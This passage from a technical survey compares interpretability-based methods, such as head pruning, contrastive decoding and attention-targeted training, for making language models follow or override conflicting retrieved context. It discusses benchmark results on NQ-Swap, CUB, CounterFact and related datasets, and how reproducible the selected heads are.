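| NQ-Swap, 8B | 60.6 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| NQ-Swap, 70B | 76.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| MemoTrap, 8B | 65.9 | 69.5 | 74.1 | – |
| MemoTrap, 70B | 68.5 | 72.0 | 74.1 | – |
| XSum, 8B | 47.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| XSum, 70B | 61.3 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

DeCoRe helped on all three tests, but context-aware decoding did much better on NQ-Swap. Context-aware decoding also led on NQ-Swap with Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, although DeCoRe had better summary scores with those two models. The unmodified models' NQ-Swap scores match those in Zhao and colleagues' test of enlarged value vectors, so the set-ups were probably the same. If so, context-aware decoding would also easily beat their method, which reached 64.5 with the 8B model.

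The entropy rule isn't always better than a well-chosen constant. The fixed version in the table uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising this to 1 gave the 8B model 67.5 on XSum, slightly more than the entropy rule did. Very large values hurt performance, and at $\alpha = 8$ the NQ-Swap score fell to 40.0.

### Does it matter which heads the copy loses?

Gema and colleagues repeated the 8B experiments with randomly chosen heads, averaging over several draws. These are the results for the entropy rule, at the number of heads that worked best for the copying heads:

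| Test | Heads pruned in the copy | Unmodified | Copying heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 10 | 60.6 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| MemoTrap | 90 | 65.9 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| XSum | 90 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 59.0 |

The copying heads clearly did better here, but random heads produced over half of the gain on XSum. Much of that gain seems to come from steering away from a damaged model's predictions, whichever heads were pruned. The comparison also favours the copying heads because it uses their best result from ten settings on each test. Random heads scored slightly higher on NQ-Swap with 70 heads pruned (62.0 against 61.5) and on MemoTrap with 10 pruned.

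Pruning without the contrast supports the idea behind the method. Removing ten copying heads lowered the NQ-Swap score from 60.6 to 42.9, while removing ten random heads left it at 61.4. The MemoTrap results are more puzzling, because removing 90 copying heads lowered accuracy by only 2 points, yet contrasting the intact model with the pruned one raised it by 8. Evidently the contrast can help even when the pruned model still answers correctly, as long as it gives the right answer a lower probability than the intact model does.

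*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) weakens the second copy differently. It spreads each chosen head's attention evenly over the preceding text, so the head still passes on information but no longer selects it. It chooses the heads by gradient importance, using questions paired with right and wrong answers. On NQ-Swap, HICD raised Llama-3-8B's score from 58.7 to 72.6 and LLaMA-7B's from 56.3 to 69.6. Context-aware decoding did about as well, reaching 72.5 and 68.2.

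These gains are much larger than DeCoRe's, but it isn't clear whether they come from spreading attention evenly or from the choice of heads. On four tests of reading and sentence completion, spreading attention beat pruning the same heads by 0.4 to 3.9 points, but that comparison left out NQ-Swap. The choice of heads also mattered. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions supplied with a relevant fact, LLaMA-7B scored 51.4% unmodified, 52.2% to 54.4% with heads chosen for other tasks and 55.8% with heads chosen for that test. Jiang and colleagues' results show that task-specific heads work better than heads chosen for other tasks, but not whether they work better than random heads.

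### Teaching a model to recognize unfaithful answers

Contrastive decoding adds a second run to every answer. Training can move most of that work to an earlier stage. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RHIO. The researchers wanted examples of the mistakes that models actually make when they write long answers from several documents. Pruning 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B cut the average faithfulness of its answers from 80% to 36%, while pruning 100 random other heads cut it only to 77%. The researchers sorted the errors by hand and found a mix similar to the intact model's, with partly invented answers the most common.

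RHIO then works as follows:

1. Prune the top 100 retrieval heads and have the model answer 5,677 questions. Treat these answers as unfaithful.
2. Collect faithful answers to the same questions from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B.
3. Train the intact model on both sets, with one marker in front of faithful answers and another in front of unfaithful ones.
4. When answering a new question, run the model with each marker and apply the contrast formula, with $\alpha = 0.2$.

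If $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the markers, $y^+$ and $y^-$ the two answers, $q$ the question and $d$ the documents, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^+ \mid m^+, q, d)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^- \mid m^-, q, d)\big]$$

The model therefore also learns to produce unfaithful answers, but only after the second marker. The researchers tested it on GroundBench, a collection of five sets of long-answer questions, and used an automatic checker to determine whether the documents supported each sentence.

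| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Trained on both kinds, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, with the contrast | 82.4 | 83.8 |

Most of the gain came from the training, so a user of the 7B model could skip the second run and keep about three quarters of the gain. The smaller model matched GPT-4o's score of 82.3.

Different models wrote the two sets of answers, so the sets differ in more than faithfulness. A model could learn to tell Llama 3.1's style from that of a damaged Llama 2. This can't be the whole explanation, since unfaithful answers from prompted Llama 2 chat models helped less. Unfaithful answers made by swapping names or relations in faithful ones helped only marginally. None of these comparisons includes training on answers from a model with random heads pruned. RHIO's random-head result shows the damage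 from pruning, not the benefit of the training.

GroundBench also uses unaltered documents that contain enough information to answer the questions. Its results show that RHIO reduces unsupported statements, but they don't show that the model will follow a document that contradicts its memory.

### Random heads as a control for training

*From Interpretability to Performance* does include the missing control, though for long documents instead of knowledge conflicts. Its method, RetMask, has the intact model and a copy without its retrieval heads respond to the same ordinary user requests. It then trains the model to prefer the intact model's response $y_w$ to the pruned copy's response $y_l$:

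$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its original version, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, compared with the original model. No person or other model has to judge the responses.

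The test was HELMET, a collection of tasks on long inputs. Averaging the published scores over all input lengths gives:

| Model | Before training | Retrieval heads pruned | Random other heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B Instruct | 35.5 | 36.8 | 34.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B Think | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.4 |

Choosing the retrieval heads was 0.5 to 2.4 points better in all four models. A second control, which could also pick retrieval heads by chance, did slightly better than RetMask on Qwen3's longest inputs but much worse on its shorter ones.

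The advantage depends on the task. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised Llama's score for re-ranking passages from 13.7 to 18.2, while the random-head versions lowered it. But the retrieval heads seem to have added little on questions with retrieved passages, which are closer to the problem of context faithfulness. There, RetMask raised the score only from 58.6 to 59.7, while pruning random heads gave 59.3 and using a smaller model's responses as the bad examples gave 60.8.

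The loss doesn't single out any heads, yet training mostly affected the ones the researchers had pruned to make the bad examples. In Llama, the average copying score of those 40 heads rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the others.

### Rewarding attention during training

Training can also target attention directly. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which uses GPT-4o to split the retrieved text into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's internal vectors to predict whether each statement conflicts with the model's memory. The researchers trained the probe on facts from before and after an artificial edit. It was 97% accurate on similar facts and 82% to 88% on the three test sets when using Llama's vectors.

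ProbeRAG puts markers around the conflicting statements and fine-tunes the model with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1 - A_{ij})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the right answer. $P$ contains every pair in which $j$ is a token in a conflicting statement and $i$ is the same token or a later one. More attention to those statements lowers the loss, but ProbeRAG doesn't specify which heads should provide it.

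The table gives exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B. ConFiQA and this version of SQuAD contain altered facts, while FaithEval contains passages whose reasoning leads to a conflicting conclusion.

| Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA, several conflicts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.1 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Full ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
| Without the attention loss | 50.9 | 80.4 | 40.2 |
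| Without the probe | 47.6 | 79.3 | 44.1 |
| Without filtering | 48.4 | 79.4 | 45.0 |

On ConFiQA, the model gained 58 points without the attention loss and another 7 with it. The training questions appear to come from another part of ConFiQA, so ordinary fine-tuning probably explains much of the improvement. The attention loss mattered more on the other two sets, where the model trained without it did worse than the unmodified model. Removing the probe also leaves the attention loss with no statements to act on, so the row without the probe tests both parts together.

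The improvement depended on choosing the right statements. The FaithEval score, measured by word overlap, was 74.4 with the normal probe, 61.7 without a probe and 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random. Accuracy peaked with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell at higher values even though attention to the conflicting statements kept rising.

Another option is to train only a few chosen heads. *AttnComp* (2025) does this in a separate component that shortens the retrieved text before the model answers. It uses selected heads from one layer to initialize a new attention layer and trains only that layer, about 0.5% of all the parameters. Before training, these heads gave a lot of attention to irrelevant passages, especially when none of the passages was relevant. The training teaches them to attend to the instruction in such cases. A head has to put its attention somewhere even when the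 documents are useless, and this training could help with that problem, which reweighting at run time doesn't solve. But the trained heads only decide which text to keep, so the answering model may still answer from memory instead.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Next-token scores | None for training | A run without the document |
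| DeCoRe | Control of individual heads | Needle tests | A run with heads pruned |
| HICD | Control of attention, and gradients | Questions with right and wrong answers | A run with attention spread evenly |
| RHIO | Trainable weights | Needle tests, and questions with documents and faithful answers | A run with the other marker, which is optional |
| RetMask | Trainable weights | Needle tests and ordinary user requests | None |
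| ProbeRAG | Trainable weights and internal vectors | Facts labelled as agreeing or conflicting with memory, and training questions | Splitting, filtering and probing the text |
| AttnComp | Internal vectors and one trainable layer | Passages labelled for relevance | Shortening the text |

Only ProbeRAG needs labelled conflicts. All the methods except context-aware decoding need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with a closed model offered through a company's service. Context-aware decoding can work with such a model if the service returns the next-token scores.

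## Do the gains hold on other conflict datasets and on real retrieved text?

A method that makes a model accept "London" as the capital of Poland may do little to help it use real search results. Most researchers test their own method on the kind of conflict they designed it for, which makes the gains hard to compare. Hagström and colleagues therefore tested seven methods on the same three datasets in their benchmark, CUB. Two are the context and memory modes of PH3, Jin and colleagues' pruning method. The others are better prompts, fine-tuning, two kinds of contrastive decoding, and a multi-step procedure in which the model first judges whether the document is relevant.

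The 11 models range from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. PH3 needs control over individual heads, and the researchers ran it on six open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### How CUB scores an answer

CUB scores a model on whether it follows gold and conflicting documents and keeps its original answer when the document is irrelevant. It checks only the first token of the answer. Hagström and colleagues average the scores separately for each kind of document, so a gain on conflicting documents can't hide a loss on irrelevant ones. They also report a finer measure based on probabilities. If a document raises the probability of its answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the model scores 0.5, because the probability rose by half of the most it could have. The two measures mostly show the same trends.

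The scoring rule for irrelevant documents is strict. Without a document, Qwen2.5-7B gives Detroit as the place where the White Stripes originated. When it is shown an unrelated sentence saying that a Japanese comic originated in Denmark, its answer changes to "Michigan" and scores 0, even though Detroit is in Michigan.

"Conflicting" also means different things in the three datasets. In CounterFact, it means a one-sentence falsehood averaging 46 characters. About 80% of the facts in this version are about capitals, which may explain why PH3 does well on it, while scaling a single head, as Yu and colleagues did, failed on a more varied version. In Natural Questions, it means a passage of about 1,800 characters in which a false answer supplied by a language model replaces the real one.

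In DRUID, the model has to answer "True", "False" or "None" to each claim, and a document counts as conflicting if it doesn't support the fact-checkers' verdict. By the published counts, 84% of these conflicting documents contain too little evidence, so the right answer is "None". A high score therefore mostly shows that the model recognizes weak evidence, which is useful but quite different from accepting "London" over "Warsaw".

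### PH3 on short statements and real passages

The table shows the scores before and after pruning in context mode, which should make a model follow its document.

| Model | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, conflicting | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 → 99.4 | 81.0 → 44.8 | 37.6 → 36.4 | 7.3 → 11.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5 → 89.7 | 91.5 → 62.4 | 43.9 → 46.3 | 9.4 → 8.7 |
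| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 62.5 | 41.1 → 40.9 | 11.6 → 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 31.7 → 42.5 | 86.2 → 59.8 | 62.8 → 59.9 | 70.3 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 96.3 | 79.0 → 16.7 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 25.9 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 54.1 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 54.7 |

On conflicting CounterFact statements, PH3 raised the average from 50% to 85%. Hagström and colleagues call this near perfect, which fits three of the models well but not Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct. On Natural Questions, the average fell from 53% to 52%, and only Pythia improved.

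Pruning lowered performance when the document was irrelevant. On CounterFact, the average score for irrelevant statements fell from 84% to 50%. The strict scoring rule doesn't explain this drop, because accuracy fell too. Qwen2.5-7B named the right place after an irrelevant statement 72.6% of the time before pruning and 6.0% afterwards. In the White Stripes example, the pruned model's answer began with "C", perhaps for Copenhagen. Pruning seems to have made the model copy or follow whatever the prompt contained, relevant or not.

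On Natural Questions with irrelevant passages, the average changed little, from 23% before pruning to 21% after. Some of these passages may in fact be relevant, since for 14% of them at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer when given the passage. DRUID has only 17 irrelevant test items, so one item changes a score by 6 points.

PH3 did better on DRUID than the researchers' overall verdict suggests. Its average score over all documents was the best of any method for three of the four Qwen models, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B from about 53% to 64%. But part of this gain probably comes from the models answering "None" more often. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score on conflicting evidence rose by 29 points, while the score on gold evidence, where "None" is always wrong, fell by 21.

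An extreme case supports this reading. When the researchers pruned Qwen2.5-7B Instruct in memory mode, its score on gold evidence dropped from 87.8% to 3.1%, while its score on conflicting evidence rose from 57.1% to 81.4%. These scores are close to those of a model that always answered "None", which would score 0% on gold evidence and about 84% on conflicting evidence.

### What the tuning chose

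Hagström and colleagues selected the PH3 heads using CounterFact, which gave the method an advantage on that dataset. For each model, they ranked the heads by path patching on facts the model could recall exactly. They then used 198 validation examples from each dataset to choose how many heads to prune, keeping the setting with the best average over gold, conflicting and irrelevant documents.

This tuning helps explain the flat results on Natural Questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it selected seven heads for CounterFact but only one for Natural Questions. More pruning might have raised the score on conflicting passages, but only by lowering the other scores. The exception was Pythia, where it selected 12 memory heads and the scores on gold and conflicting passages rose by 2 to 3 points.

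The labels also stopped matching the modes. In Qwen2.5-7B, context mode pruned only one head for Natural Questions. Path patching had labelled it a context head, and memory mode pruned it too. The two modes also shared a pruned head in Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. A head's effect on short statements is evidently a poor guide to whether pruning it will push the model towards a Wikipedia passage or towards its own memory.

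PH3 may have been less precise on the Qwen models than Jin and colleagues intended. The smaller models have 12 heads per layer and the larger ones have 28, but the published head numbers never go above 1 and 3 respectively. Heads in these models share keys and values in groups of six or seven, which makes two groups per layer in the smaller models and four in the larger ones. Each "head" on the list may therefore be a whole group, or the search may have covered only a few heads per layer. Neither problem would affect the results for GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

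### How much of the gain could a better prompt provide?

Hagström and colleagues suspect that PH3 looks good on CounterFact partly because the default prompt there was poor. For the base models, it contained only the false statement and an unfinished sentence, while the prompts for the other two datasets included instructions and two worked examples.

The "better prompt" method tried about a dozen prompts for each dataset and kept the best. On the six models also tested with PH3, it raised the average score for conflicting CounterFact statements to 97%, compared with 85% for PH3. It also did less harm on irrelevant statements, averaging 74% to PH3's 50%. GPT-4.1 mini's score on conflicting statements rose from 2.6% to 100%. These models accepted false statements without any change to their attention heads once the prompt made clear that the user wanted them to.

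The better prompt added only about 3 points on conflicting Natural Questions passages and lowered the average on conflicting DRUID evidence by 4, so prompting didn't solve the realistic cases either. If a prompt already explains the task, there seems to be little left for rewording or pruning to correct.

To compare all the methods, the researchers scored each combination of model and method on faithfulness, the average of its scores on gold and conflicting documents, and robustness, its score on irrelevant documents. They then listed the combinations that no other combination beat on both. None of the 12 on the list uses PH3. Two use better prompts, both on CounterFact, and four use the multi-step procedure, which also works through prompts.

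Model size partly explains that absence, because the researchers didn't run PH3 on the 32-billion-parameter models that make up most of the entries for the realistic datasets. It can't explain the absence on CounterFact, where Pythia-6.9B scored 99.8% for faithfulness and 86.1% for robustness with a better prompt, but 94.0% and 62.4% with PH3. The list also appears to leave out models available only through a company's service. GPT-4.1 with a better prompt isn't on it, although its scores of 97.8% and 94.0% were high enough to displace at least two of the entries.

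The multi-step procedure was the most robust method because the model can discard a document it judges irrelevant and answer without it. But models often discarded documents because they were false, even when told to ignore their own knowledge. They wrote feedback of the form "X is Y, not Z. Therefore, the context is irrelevant". Qwen2.5-32B Instruct recognized only 20% of the conflicting CounterFact statements as relevant, compared with nearly all of the gold ones. The procedure can therefore discard documents that should override a model's outdated knowledge.

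### From capitals to companies

Li and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. To restore memorized answers with PH3, they chose heads using only conflicts about capitals, then used the same heads for five other kinds of fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 200 examples for choosing the heads. "No conflict" is the unmodified model's accuracy when the prompt contains no false statement, so it shows roughly how much there is to restore.

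| Model and relation | No conflict | Substitution, unmodified | Substitution, PH3 | Coherent, PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, official languages | 96.9 | 23.5 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-2b, athletes' sports | 93.4 | 18.1 | 71.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-2b, company headquarters | 64.2 | 0.7 | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2b, book authors | 73.0 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, official languages | 95.7 | 46.9 | 90.7 | 84.0 |
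| Llama 2 7B, athletes' sports | 90.4 | 9.0 | 87.4 | 37.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, company headquarters | 75.2 | 1.1 | 74.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, book authors | 81.4 | 47.0 | 92.0 | 70.9 |

They conclude that PH3 transfers mainly to closely related facts, such as from capitals to official languages. That fits the Gemma results fairly well, except on athletes' sports, but not the Llama 2 results on substitution conflicts, where heads chosen on capitals restored almost all of the model's stored knowledge about company headquarters.

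In Llama 2, the transfer failed because of the document's form. Accuracy fell from 74.0% on short statements to 12.1% when a fluent paragraph supported the false headquarters. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, falling from 55.3% to 9.4%. JuICE, the two-run method, still reached 73.6% and 74.8% on these paragraphs, so the models had not lost the facts. In Phi-2, PH3 barely worked in either form, raising the average from 31.8% to 34.3% on substitution conflicts and leaving it at zero on coherent ones.

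The gains also transferred only partially when Li and colleagues used PH3 to make models follow the context. Across six models, PH3 added an average of 23 points on Proverb Ending, the task they used to choose the heads, but only 9 on NQ-Swap.

That is still better than the small loss on conflicting Natural Questions passages in CUB. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues could tune the pruning only for following the context, whereas the CUB tuning also took irrelevant passages into account. Their unmodified models also started lower, at 10% to 39%, compared with 38% to 66% for the six in CUB.

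### The same question in different words

The most recent test of how stable these conflicts are doesn't involve any interventions. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital experiments of Yu and colleagues on 31 models and changed the rest of the prompt while keeping the false statement. In one experiment they used five ways of asking for the capital after "The capital of Poland is London". Three of these show how much the wording matters in Qwen3-14B, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the two cities:

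| How the prompt continues | Share of memorized answers |
|---|---|
| "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | 0.0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71.0% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95.0% |

The 95-point difference was the largest in the study, although the abstract says "up to 80". Qwen3-32B was nearly as sensitive, going from 2.1% to 95.2%. In the Pythia family, the difference between the most and least favourable wording grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. Only the GPT-2 models were fairly stable, with differences of 7 to 16 points.

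Other changes to the prompt had large and sometimes strange effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of document answers from 29% to 93%. The share was 41% when the same text came before the false statement. But the inserted text lowered the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Fluent paragraphs that argued for the false answer had a more consistent effect, raising the share in all 31 models by a median of 19 points.

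Showing the false statement twice was enough to make Pythia models of every size prefer the document's city on 85% to 97% of prompts. The paragraphs used as coherent conflicts also repeat the false answer, so some of their effect may come from repetition.

The researchers also replaced the statement with its negation, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-160m then preferred "London" on 97% of prompts, about the same as before. In Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. A small model that answers "London" may just be repeating a city from the prompt, which is not context faithfulness.

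Further training after the initial stage had no consistent effect on how often models gave memorized answers. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of these answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. One caveat is that the researchers gave every model plain text, without the chat format that the further-trained versions expect.

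These results show that the size of a measured gain depends heavily on the prompt, even with the same model and facts. If Qwen3-14B prefers the document's city on every prompt in the question form, no intervention can make it more faithful there. With "Of course", an intervention could gain up to 95 points. The results don't show that head interventions fail with other wordings.

Li and colleagues' tests of JuICE on reworded prompts show that an intervention's gain can grow even as its final accuracy falls, because the unmodified model does worse. They used JuICE to restore Llama 2's memorized answers in substitution conflicts. With the original wording, it raised average accuracy from 25.9% to 82.5%, a gain of 57 points. With new wordings, which include openings such as "According to the textbook", it raised accuracy from 3.4% to 75.7%, a gain of 72 points. Reporting the final accuracy for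 several wordings would be more informative than reporting a gain for one. Nobody has published results for several wordings for the single head that Yu and colleagues scaled.

Wording might also change what a head does, as longer documents seem to. Testing this would require ranking the heads again for each of the five wordings.

### When examples in the prompt disagree

Search systems often return several passages, which may contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a simple version of this problem in which the model's memory is of no use. They gave models several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation and asked them to apply it to new numbers. They altered one example so that its answer came from a different operation, such as multiplication instead of addition. A second task used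 made-up words for real concepts.

One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. In the arithmetic task, when the bad example made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the false rule 81% of the time. The damage also depended on the bad example's position in the list, although the examples were independent and equally informative.

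The researchers looked for two kinds of heads. "Vulnerability heads" attend strongly to one example and change their output a lot when someone alters it. For the head's output $o$ at the end of the prompt, the change is

$$S = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{altered}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

and the score is $S$ multiplied by the attention the head pays to that example. "Susceptible heads" are those whose direct support for the correct rule over the false one falls most when the bad example appears. The first kind occurred mostly in early and middle layers and the second in late layers.

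The table shows how disabling eight heads changed accuracy on the arithmetic task with one bad example. The figures are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

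The comparison with random heads makes it fairly clear that the choice of heads matters. But most of the gains are small, and they don't grow steadily with the number of heads disabled. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling five vulnerability heads had no effect, disabling eight gave the best result in the study, and disabling ten gave 8.2%.

Some of the effect carried over to the other task. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Disabling ten susceptible heads chosen using the made-up-word task improved performance on the arithmetic task by 3.8% on average. Jiao and colleagues see this as a possible general remedy. It would help only when most of the examples are right, so it would not work for a search that returns one correct page and seven copies of a rumour.

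### When an image contradicts memory

A picture can also conflict with what a model has learned. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five vision-language models images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". Unlike the Poland prompt, these questions make clear which source the answer should come from.

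The models described the pictures well but often failed to ignore them when asked for an object's usual colour. They answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the picture showed a normal object, and 18% to 56% of the time when it showed a recoloured one.

To find the heads involved, the researchers kept the image fixed and swapped one head's activation between the two questions. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the colour in the picture. The score for a head is

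$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where the source is the run that supplies the activation and the target is the run that receives it. A score of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that this one head carried over the whole difference between the two questions. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network.

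Setting these heads to zero at the last position changed between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge. They contrast this with the more balanced competition that Jin and colleagues found in text, where pruning heads could make a model favour either source.

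The asymmetry limits what pruning can achieve here, because removing the heads makes a model follow the picture more closely, which it already does too often. The selection method also doesn't show what the heads do. Only the question differs between the two runs, so a head might be selected because it responds to the word "usually", even if it carries no knowledge about strawberries. The researchers do separate heads that steer information from heads that write the colour into the residual stream, and only the second kind would fit the label "memory head".

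The results also apply only to images on which the model answered both questions correctly, which for the weakest model, Qwen-VL 3B, is at most 83 of the 469. The override worked in these cases, so they can't show whether it fails on the other images because the same heads are too weak or for another reason.

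## Are the same heads found again with other data, methods and models?

Pruning and scaling both start from a list of heads. If a second search gives a different list, the first list may have been partly luck, or several lists may work about equally well. The intervention would be unreliable only if luck was the reason. Researchers have repeated such searches with new examples, other scoring methods, other kinds of fact and other models, and they find the same heads much more consistently in some of these tests than in others.

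### How to compare two lists

The simplest measure is the number of heads that two lists share. It needs a baseline, because random lists also share some heads. For lists of $k_1$ and $k_2$ heads from a model with $H$ heads,

$$\text{overlap expected by chance} = \frac{k_1 k_2}{H}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 32 heads share one on average, and two random lists of 64 share four. This baseline is too low if both searches find heads mostly in the same layers. If both lists came only from the upper half of the network, two lists of 32 would share two heads on average by chance.

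Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists. It gives lower figures for the same overlap. Two lists of 32 heads with 8 in common share a quarter of their heads, but their Jaccard index is 8/56, or 14%.

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two methods rank all the heads. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Since most heads have little effect, the correlation depends largely on heads that nobody would prune.

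Neither measure shows whether two lists have the same effect. For that, researchers have to disable each list in turn. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, uses

$$E(S) = \bar r - t$$

where $t$ is the task score with the heads in list $S$ disabled and $\bar r$ is the average score over three random lists. Each random list has the same number of heads in each layer as $S$. Two lists with few heads in common can still have similar values of $E$, for example if they contain heads that back each other up.

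### New examples

The heads that Yu and colleagues scored varied in role between small batches of prompts, and they found a different memory head in Pythia-1.4b with a second sample. Both heads could switch the model's answers, so the second result shows that more than one head would have worked, not that the first choice was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested larger lists by running their query-focused search on three separate samples of 128 questions. Any two samples shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about four expected by chance, and 50 to 57 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with about five. The remaining differences hardly affected how well each list ranked search results, with scores from 49.7 to 49.9 in Llama and from 44.2 to 44.5 in Qwen.

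Changing the kind of data had a somewhat larger effect. When Llama had to find relevant passages in a long chat history, its recall was 85.6% with heads chosen on such histories and 83.9% with heads chosen on Natural Questions. Heads chosen on texts of 32,000 tokens worked almost as well on chat histories of 128,000 tokens as heads chosen at that length (85.2% versus 85.6%). The gap was wider on a mixture of two other datasets (63.9 versus 67.2).

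These tests measure how well the heads' attention picks out text, which is easier to achieve than a change in the model's answer. Li and colleagues tested pruning by running PH3 once with 200 examples for choosing heads and once with only four. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The context columns cover the four MemoTrap tasks and NQ-Swap, and the memory columns cover six kinds of fact in substitution conflicts.

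| Model | Context: unmodified | Context: 4 examples | Context: 200 examples | Memory: unmodified | Memory: 4 examples | Memory: 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 45.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 11.3 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 37.1 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 | 45.1 | 55.6 | 11.0 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 38.2 | 44.1 | 50.8 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| Phi-2 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 34.3 |
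| StableLM 2 | 40.2 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 14.1 | 56.6 | 64.5 |

In the context direction, Llama 2 gained only 2 points with four examples, compared with 17 with 200. On NQ-Swap, its accuracy was 24.5% unmodified, 25.3% with four examples and 48.2% with 200. Four examples were nearly enough, however, to restore its memorized answers. With four examples, Gemma kept most of its gain in the context direction and about half of its gain toward memorized answers.

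The number of examples that a search needs therefore depends on both the model and the goal. One reason may be that the researchers chose heads for memory using conflicts about capitals, where every prompt asks for the same kind of answer, but chose heads for context using proverbs. They also used only one set of four examples in each direction, so chance could explain some of these differences.

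Li and colleagues' own method, JuICE, needed fewer examples. In Gemma, it worked well with one to ten. It discards heads whose effect changes direction between types of conflict, which may make it less vulnerable to chance results in a small sample.

The order of the material in a prompt can also change which heads are selected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads separately for several orderings of the evidence. The ordering labelled "front" gave one head, and "back" gave twelve others. Three runs with random ordering gave eight, seven and six heads. Five heads appeared in all three runs, including the "front" head and three of the "back" heads. The search on varied prompts seems to have found a set of heads that a search on any one fixed ordering would partly miss.

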